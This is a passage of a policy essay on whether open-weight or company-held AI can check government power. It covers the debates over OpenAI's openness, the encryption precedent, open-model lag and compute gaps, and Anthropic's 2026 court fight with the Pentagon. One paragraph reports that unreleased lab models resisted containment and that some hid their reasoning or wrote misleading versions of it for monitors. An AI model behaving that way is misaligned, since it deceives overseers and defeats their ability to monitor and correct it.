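The levelling argument implies a deeper limit. Strikes and mass protests work largely because rulers need the people who take part, or the soldiers they would send to disperse them. Once AI had replaced both groups, even a perfectly organised strike would matter much less. Private AI can help citizens keep a government dependent on them, but it would do little to restrain one that no longer needed them.

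### Many good users against a few bad ones

When Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others launched OpenAI in December 2015, Musk and Altman defended wide access to AI in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Musk saw a choice between many AIs and a few, and Afflictor's *We Want AI To Be Widespread* quotes him as saying that "probably many is good". He wanted each person's AI to extend that person's will, as email and phone apps already seemed to.

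Levy asked whether giving many people AI would also empower a Dr Evil. Altman replied that humanity already keeps its villains in check because most people are good, and that many AIs could do the same. He thought it would be far worse if Dr Evil got hold of a single dominant AI that nothing could counteract. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes Musk's view that the best defence against misuse is "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

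Zuckerberg applies the same idea to superintelligence. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. Likewise, if only one person had a superintelligence for hacking, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

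The lawyer example works because courts already hear both sides under common rules. Where judges take orders from the government, a better lawyer makes little difference. Even in a fair court, one side may have more compute than the other, since Meta plans to offer everyone a free version and auction extra compute to those who will pay for it.

The hacking example depends on defenders repairing a weakness before attackers exploit it. Biological attacks are harder to defend against, because an attacker has to succeed only once and defenders need vaccines, factories and time. Zuckerberg replies that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done serious damage. He would limit access to dangerous materials, speed up the approval of new treatments, and change course if harmful cases emerged. But by then nobody could recall an open-weight model that people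 had already downloaded.

Containing dangerous users also conflicts with checking the government. Zuckerberg wants a balance of power that favours individuals, yet he also says that those who keep bad actors in check, including the police and the military, must always have more power and resources than the people they guard against. To help them, he wants laboratories to give the government unfinished versions of new models before the public gets the final ones. This advantage would make wide access safer if the government used it only against criminals, but a government that treated its critics as criminals would have the same advantage over them.

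Zuckerberg acknowledges that self-improving AI could upset the balance. He imagines a system that learns to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity. If everyone else's efficiency stayed the same, that system would need only about 1 per cent of the world's compute to outweigh the rest combined. He proposes that Meta and like-minded companies build enough compute to keep up with self-improving rivals, while reserving most of it for the public. People's safety would then depend on the success and good faith of a few companies, and much less on the AI that ordinary people held themselves.

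Platformer, a technology newsletter, criticised the essay for turning AI safety into a question of who holds power instead of whether anyone can control the systems. Zuckerberg does discuss control, but he expects market pressure to bring much of it about. He argues that billions of people will use personal agents only if they trust them, so companies will have solved alignment with individuals' interests by the time agents are that widely used. But people can trust a product that later fails them, and an agent that behaves well when planning a family's meals may not when it has far more power.

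### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered Musk and Altman within days of OpenAI's launch. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015) begins with an imaginary history. In the 1920s, rich and educated people fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, because uranium is scarce. Their physicists discover a bomb that anyone can build without uranium, using parts from a Ford Model T engine. But a builder who makes a mistake will blow up half the planet. To prevent a monopoly, the elites send instructions to every household, and within a week both halves of the planet are destroyed.

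Musk and Altman worried about a villain using AI, but Alexander worried more about AI that nobody could use safely, because a single careless owner could then cause a disaster. He joked that we should "cry tears of joy" if Dr Evil managed to control the first superintelligence, since that would be more control than we had any right to expect.

Alexander therefore replaced Dr Evil with two other characters. Dr Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and will test hers for as long as necessary. Dr Amoral just wants to finish first, and he has the advantage because building an AI is quicker without years of testing. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would join Dr Good and give her a large lead. But if she publishes her work while she is still testing, Dr Amoral can download it and switch it on, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon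 the AI is used.

Alexander's next argument depends on how fast AI improves. If it improves slowly and stays easy to control, he thought a private monopoly would be tolerable and probably temporary. People once feared that Microsoft would dominate computing forever, but Apple and Google overtook it. The government could also break up or regulate a company that became too powerful, and it would probably act against anyone who became even a quarter as powerful as itself.

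In a hard takeoff, AI would go from far below human ability to far above it in weeks. A private owner could then overtake the government before it had time to react. Giving everyone a copy would not help, because there would be little time between the first useful AI and one that nobody controlled. If the AI did stay obedient, Dr Evil would be a real threat after all, and publishing the research would help him. Alexander concluded that open AI offers only modest benefits if progress is slow and risks human extinction if it is fast.

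In the slow half of the dilemma, Alexander relies on the government to restrain a company, but the levelling argument is about who will restrain the government. His nearest answer is that the United States, after bombing two Japanese cities, mostly failed to press its advantage while it alone had nuclear weapons. That monopoly lasted four years, and nuclear weapons are of little use for controlling a country's own population. His reply therefore doesn't refute the first three steps of the levelling argument.

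Only part of the fourth step holds up. Deterrence looks even less promising, because a government that moves against any rival a quarter as strong as itself would not wait for its citizens to catch up. In a hard takeoff, good users would also have no time to contain bad ones, and might have no AI that obeyed them. But a dissident can plan a protest without superintelligence or the strength to fight an army, so Alexander's reply hardly weakens the argument about private organising. It also doesn't rule out sharing AI among a few institutions, since that group could exclude Dr Amoral.

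Emails published by Internal Tech Emails show that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, sent the reply to Musk, one of the people it was aimed at. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, accepted that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness could help someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware" build an unsafe one that might then go through a hard takeoff. As AI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open." OpenAI later published that line as evidence that Musk had known its mission did not require it to open-source AGI. Sutskever's remark about hardware also counts against the levelling argument, because whoever owns the most computers, usually a large company or a state, can do the most with published research.

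Alexander has since softened his position, and in August 2026 he described himself as neutral on open-weight models in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He explained that in 2015 he and other critics had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone who had them run a frontier laboratory. Progress turned out to need so much compute that people who download a model can use it but can't improve on it. This makes Dr Amoral less dangerous, but it also leaves ordinary citizens less able to counter the state.

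Alexander now thinks open weights could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or as "corporate serfs" who use AI only on a company's terms. He still doubts that open weights will last, because he expects criminals to use them for a serious attack and governments to ban them afterward. He would rather wait for that to happen than campaign for a ban now.

### The fight over encryption

The closest precedent for privately held AI checking a government is the American dispute over public encryption in the 1990s. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies soon spread abroad, although American law treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three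 years, then dropped the case without charging him.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. It would encrypt phone calls, but the government would hold copies of the keys so that investigators could listen in. Civil-liberties groups and technology companies objected, a researcher found a flaw in the design, and hardly anyone bought it. By 2000 the government had lifted most of its restrictions on exporting encryption. Officials had warned that criminals would use encryption to avoid detection, and some did, but it also became a routine part of banking, shopping and private conversation.

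A reader's comment on the Open Source Defense newsletter attributes this victory to the technology "being impossible to stop more than any legal argument". That understates the role of the lawsuits and of the software companies that lobbied because they were losing foreign sales. But the commenter reasonably concludes that AI companies with huge losses and expensive data centres are vulnerable to official pressure, while models that people run on their own machines are much harder to suppress.

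The encryption precedent fits private planning best, because a local model, like PGP, lets people keep their thoughts and plans from the authorities. The precedent fits much less well when AI can also do harm, because encryption protects its users but gives them little power over others. Criminals do use encryption to lock victims' files and demand a ransom, but they first have to break in by some other means, and a capable AI model can help them do that.

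Encryption also gave the weaker side an unusual advantage. A home computer could run PGP at full strength, and a message that took the sender a moment to encrypt could take an eavesdropper enormous effort to break. With AI, more computing power gives more ability, so a state can get much more out of a model than a citizen running the same model on a laptop. Zuckerberg counts this as a safeguard because it gives the police and the military an edge over criminals, but it also gives them the same edge over dissidents.

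## How does AI open to the public compare with what states and leading labs can use?

Citizens who want to use AI to check a government's power are at a large disadvantage. The models they can download are weaker than the best ones companies sell, which are weaker than some that companies keep to themselves. Even citizens who have the same model as the state have far less computing power to run it on, and this is a much bigger disadvantage than having weaker models.

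### How far behind are open-weight models?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best models that anyone could pay to use. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368.

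The lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it fell another day behind each day after that. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind (2024), DeepSeek-R1 was 130 (2025) and Kimi K3 was 95 (2026). Open-weight developers have kept pace for two years but have not clearly narrowed the gap.

Epoch AI found a longer lag. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared models available between January and May 2026 using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They counted an open model as caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. The average lag would have been six months rather than four if they had required the open model to have the higher estimated score.

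A six-month lag fits the size of the gap better than a four-month lag. The best open model was on average 8 points below the best closed one, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, while four months of progress is less than 5 points. If progress became twice as fast, a four-month lag would mean a gap of more than 9 points, so open models could stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in ability.

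The lag matters more for some jobs than others. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Firefox maker Mozilla, compares models by how long a person would need to do the tasks they can handle. Open and closed models could both do tasks of under eight hours, and neither could do tasks of more than twelve, so the lag mattered only for tasks in between. Someone translating a leaflet would lose nothing by using an open model, but a journalist searching a huge leak might lose a lot. In a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens (the words and word fragments that models read), Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41.

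The lag in hacking skills seems to be longer. The British estimate of four to seven months comes from the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper tests models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

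The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models were catching up. But AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models."

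### The models that labs keep to themselves

All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that companies have released. Edwards and Emberson point out that this comparison understates the gap whenever a lab is holding back a better model, and the leading labs were doing so in 2026.

In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though smaller than the jump to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions it never meant to release.

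By November the concern had become much more serious. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the stronger models could be released safely. In internal tests these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain. Some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all.

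Mills's sources are anonymous and don't say how far ahead the internal models are, but public evidence supports part of their account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. In the replies Mills quotes, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied having stronger internal models. OpenAI mentioned new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

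If a company's internal model were six months ahead of the one it sells, a citizen using an open model three months behind the public frontier would be nine months behind the company, or between 10 and 11 ECI points at the recent pace. The government's position is less clear. It does not automatically get the internal models, although American officials can see some new models before most customers do. If a company chose or was required to give its government an internal model, the government would have an advantage that public tests would not reveal.

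Some people want companies to keep their most capable models in-house permanently and give outsiders access only through products for business, science and mathematics. Companies already restrict some dangerous abilities in a similar way. When OpenAI announced the release of its Astra model, it limited the strongest cybersecurity functions to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Citizens would still benefit from products based on the in-house models, but only for the purposes that a company allowed.

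### Who has the computing power?

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but hardly anyone has the hardware to run it at home. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*), which would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even if compressed to four bits each. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes, so a household would need about 44 cards just to load the model.

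People at home therefore use smaller models. Mozilla finds that the best open model that runs on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below the overall leader on a widely used index, while the best one for a single server scores 10 points below. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. A careful dissident with a good home computer may be up to a year behind, rather than three months.

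A newspaper or medium-sized firm could buy a server, and anyone with a modest budget can rent time on one. One host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Renting is still hosted access, but a customer refused by one host can take the same model to another, perhaps in another country, which isn't possible with ChatGPT. Renting can also be very cheap. AISI estimated that a full run of its simulated attack would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

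The leading laboratories have vastly more computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, or 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute. Anthropic probably used over a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. These three companies and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the total. The rest likely went to such things as recommendation systems, smaller AI companies and open-weight models.

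Others can still rent a lot of compute, but the leading labs could soon take much of it. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic had 20 per cent of the world's compute and their share kept growing by a third each year, they would have about 80 per cent within five years. Josh You shows in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

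Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went to research and development, and less than a third to running Claude for customers. Parekh (2026), in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, describes one research run at Anthropic that produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. By his estimate, a customer on a $200-a-month plan could get about 3 million tokens in that time. At list prices the run would have cost about $1,250, which a small charity could afford, but the charity could not have bought access to the model because it was unreleased.

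States own less AI hardware than companies do. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20 per cent. A rich state can make up for this by buying computing power from companies, and in an emergency it may be able to order them to put its work first.

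### Why the same weights do not give the same power

Someone with more compute can run more copies of a model, let each copy reason for longer, and try again when one fails. A government with a thousand times as much compute as a group of activists could use the same model to read a thousand times as many messages.

Economists often describe unequal contests with a formula associated with Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying:

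influence = *a*ᵐ / (*a*ᵐ + *b*ᵐ)

Here *a* and *b* are the resources of the two sides, and the result is the first side's share of influence over the outcome, or its chance of winning. The exponent *m* sets how much an advantage in resources counts. If *m* is 0, resources make no difference and each side gets half. If *m* is 1, influence is proportional to resources.

If the state has ten times the citizens' resources and *m* is 1, the citizens' influence is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9 per cent. If *m* is 0.5, we use the square root of the resource ratio, and their influence is 1 / (1 + 3.16), or 24 per cent. The table adds a state with a thousand times the resources. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *m* for a contest between citizens and a government.

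| Citizens' resources to the state's | Citizens' influence if *m* = 1 | Citizens' influence if *m* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 9.1% | 24.0% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.1% |

The formula also suggests that a better model might help only a little. If the state has a thousand times the citizens' compute, and their weaker model gets only half as much out of each chip as the state's does, their influence would be 2.2 per cent with *m* at 0.5. Giving them the state's model would raise it to 3.1 per cent. This assumes that the weaker model can do the job at all. If it can't, more copies may not help, and a better model could matter a great deal.

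Lowering *m* helps citizens much more. If *m* were one sixth, citizens with a thousandth of the state's resources would have 24 per cent of the influence, the same share they had with a tenth of the state's resources when *m* was 0.5. Citizens can rarely match the state's resources, but they can look for contests in which resources matter less.

### What a state adds to AI

Compute is only part of a state's advantage. A state also has police and soldiers who can act on what its AI finds. It holds tax, border and police files, and often camera footage and phone records, that no group of citizens could collect, and it can compel companies to hand over their records. It can also influence what companies sell. OpenAI delayed the broad rollout of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 after a request from the White House, Axios reported.

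A state can also cut people off from networks and electricity. During the protests of November 2019, the Iranian government shut down most of the country's internet access for about a week. An open-weight model on a laptop would have kept working, but most owners could not have sent the results to anyone online. A large data centre is even more exposed because it needs a grid connection, which officials can refuse.

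Some of the best evidence that AI strengthens a government against protesters comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) matched local governments' purchases of facial recognition with news reports of protests and other unrest, and found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest. To test whether it worked, the economists looked at weather that makes protests more likely, because the places that bought more often had more unrest to begin with, which would distort a simple comparison with places that bought little. Such weather led to less unrest where the authorities had already bought more facial recognition.

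The companies that won these contracts also went on to develop more software for both government and private customers, and became more likely to export. This counts against the hope that AI companies will act as a counterweight to the state, because in this case government spending on repression helped fund the companies' progress.

The study measures facial recognition from before today's language models, in a country without independent courts. It also relies on news reports, which miss many protests. If the police used the cameras partly to disperse small protests before reporters noticed, the study would count those protests as prevented. Dispersing them would still be a success for the police, but a smaller one than preventing them.

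An earlier study, *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2021), found that surveillance can also change how a government treats everyone else. Chinese counties that adopted a digital surveillance system arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. The levelling argument predicts this pattern, because a government that can identify its opponents has less need to keep the whole population content.

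### What the weaker side may not have to match

Even in China, surveillance has not ended protest. In November 2022 a fire killed at least ten people in Ürümqi, and many Chinese people blamed Covid lockdowns for trapping the victims. Crowds gathered in cities across the country, some holding up blank sheets of paper, and videos of the protests spread faster than censors could delete them. The government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks. The protests may not have been decisive, since the virus was already spreading and the economy was suffering. But the protesters organised with far fewer resources than the state. Many later faced consequences when the police traced them, reportedly with the help of phone data.

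Leaking can take even fewer resources. In the Panama Papers leak, one anonymous source gave journalists 11.5 million documents from a law firm that set up offshore companies. Iceland's prime minister stepped aside within days of their publication in 2016. Most of the work was in reading the documents, which took more than 370 journalists about a year. An open-weight model months behind the frontier could do much of the first sorting on a newspaper's own machines, so the newspaper wouldn't have to share the documents with an AI company.

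Hiding is harder than leaking because a leak has to succeed only once, while an underground group has to escape notice every week. If its chance of discovery were only 3 per cent a week, its chance of lasting a year would be about 20 per cent. AI probably makes hiding even harder, because a government that can have software read everyone's messages needs far fewer people to watch them. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people, and even more informers, to watch a country of 16 million. In the formula, AI may raise *m* in the contests where citizens used to benefit because the state couldn't pay attention to everyone.

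### Why have open-weight models stayed close?

Open-weight developers have kept up with the leaders while using much less compute. Our World in Data lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the model with the highest known training compute, about 940 septillion calculations, and the top seven models all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Comparing models of similar ability is fairer. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the ECI and took 5.8 septillion calculations to train. GPT-5 had scored 150 nearly six months earlier and took about 66 septillion. Epoch AI calls the GPT-5 estimate speculative, but it would have to be about eleven times too high for the two models to have used the same compute.

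A follower can spend less because the leader has already shown what works. It can also train its model on answers from the leader's model, which is called distillation. By the autumn of 2026 governments were arguing about how much this helped followers. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

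Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), published in November, describes a disagreement over how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed American official said Washington saw it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. These accounts do not settle how large a factor it was, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A company that only imitated other models' answers would struggle to overtake them, yet Mozilla notes that Kimi K3 went straight to first place in a ranking of website coding based on developers' blind votes.

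Distillation may explain how Chinese companies build good models, but it doesn't explain why they give them away. Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish the weights of Kimi K3. Three days after unveiling the model, it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had outgrown its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights would let K3 spread on other organisations' machines and compete with American models. Moonshot would have less reason to publish if it had enough chips to serve everyone itself.

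### What could end this?

Governments could restrict the publication of open models. Mozilla's chief technology officer writes that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) describes how the two companies have pressed for closer scrutiny of open models. Critics such as David Sacks reply that such rules could protect the largest companies from competition. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a decision by Beijing to block their release abroad could matter even more than an American ban.

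The leading laboratories could also create a gap without any new law, by not releasing their best models. Competitors cannot distil a model they cannot query. If a laboratory also used that model to speed up its own research, it would pull ahead while its rivals had less to learn from. A comparison of released models might still show open weights only three months behind.

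## Can a company that owns frontier AI refuse its own government?

If anyone outside the state can refuse a government the AI it wants, the companies that build frontier models can. In 2026 Anthropic tried.

### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could kill without a person making the decision.

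Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reconstructed the dispute over these two bans from emails and sworn statements in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

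The bans were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, so it might never have known if the Pentagon had violated them. It also could not alter or switch off a model already running on military systems.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon AI contract. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

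Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred anyone who did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this meant that military suppliers could not use Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

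Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo had called Anthropic "hostile", emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

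### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One is section 3252, a defence procurement law from 2010, which Anthropic challenged before Lin in San Francisco. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies have to challenge orders under that act in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

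Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. But the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years, while praising Claude and giving the company a top-secret clearance. When Lin asked whether officials could cancel a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

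She also found that the government violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no warning and no chance to respond. A warning might have corrected a basic mistake in Michael's memo, which claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The government stopped arguing this once Anthropic explained how its models worked.

The designation broke section 3252 as well. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin read it as aimed at covert attacks rather than open disagreements about a contract. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, and Hegseth had not done so. Michael had written the risk assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic, although the Pentagon's rules give that job to its intelligence chief. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors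 from doing any business with Anthropic.

Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also said the Pentagon could stop buying Claude whenever it liked, as long as it did so lawfully.

The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation while the case continued. It reasoned that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, weighed less than judges interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority.

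Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought it reasonable to call Anthropic a risk after the company refused the two uses. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail. At the May hearing, he had been willing to set aside the claim about a real-time kill switch, but said the Pentagon still had a concern because "the model is unpredictable," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer warned that Anthropic might come up with "new red lines" later.

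Both are reasonable concerns for a military choosing a supplier. But every lab's models are unpredictable in this way, so Anthropic differed mainly in that it had refused and officials no longer trusted it. Ending the contract would have dealt with that. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

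Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, although the courts disagree about whether the government retaliated. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026). Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

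Anthropic therefore entered December barred from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but it could still sell to other agencies and to contractors for their other work. It may lose some of that contractor business too. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, and cautious ones may do so even though Hegseth had no power to order it.

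### Could the Pentagon simply buy from someone else?

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also set limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Much of the wording it published tied these limits to existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government can change. OpenAI tightened the surveillance language a few days later, after public criticism. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms before the break with Anthropic.

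One company's refusal does little to constrain the government when several others can do the job. Suppose five companies could supply the Pentagon, and each had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others did. The chance that all five would refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the Pentagon would have about a 67 per cent chance of finding a willing supplier.

Real companies also have to consider what their rivals will do. A company that expects a rival to accept has less reason to refuse, because it would lose the contract and the government would get its AI anyway. This is the same trap as in the two-by-two game, with refusing in place of full testing. Companies can't easily escape it by agreeing to refuse together, because a joint boycott by competitors could break antitrust law. Employees have more freedom to act across companies, and a group of OpenAI and Google employees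 filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Having many owners of frontier AI prevents a monopoly, but it also makes it easier for a government to find one that will comply. Open-weight models make a company's refusal even less effective, because the military can run them without the developer's help.

Switching suppliers does take time and work. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, and contractors had built it into their own products. A company also has more leverage when it offers something its rivals don't. In April, weeks after the designation, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using it. Anthropic's leverage depends on how far it is ahead of the best supplier willing to accept the government's terms. If that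 lead is three months, a refusal sets the government back by little more than three months.

### How much further could a government go?

The American government has stronger tools than a supply chain label. The table lists the main ones in rough order of force.

| Tool | Legal basis in the United States | Use against AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The government's freedom to choose its suppliers | The "any lawful use" clause of 2026 |
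| Exclusion from procurement | Debarment rules, section 3252 and the 2018 supply chain act | The designations of Anthropic in March 2026 |
| Export and release controls | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for exports; weaker authority over release at home | Michael's threat of export controls; the June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Emergency production powers | The Defense Production Act of 1950 | Compulsory reports on safety tests under Biden; Hegseth's threat to Anthropic |
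| Nationalisation | An act of Congress, with compensation | None |

Export controls can hurt a company that has never sold anything to the government. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can also legally count as an export, so a strict rule could prevent some of a lab's engineers from accessing its models.

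The government's authority over releases at home is less settled. The president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but he needs a basis in the Constitution or a statute to command a private company. The review Trump set up in June 2026 is formally voluntary, but a company that needs the government's goodwill for contracts, power stations or foreign sales may comply without checking whether the law requires it to.

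The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. But its regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it did not supply Claude without its two restrictions. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act, so no court has decided whether it can force an AI company to remove such restrictions.

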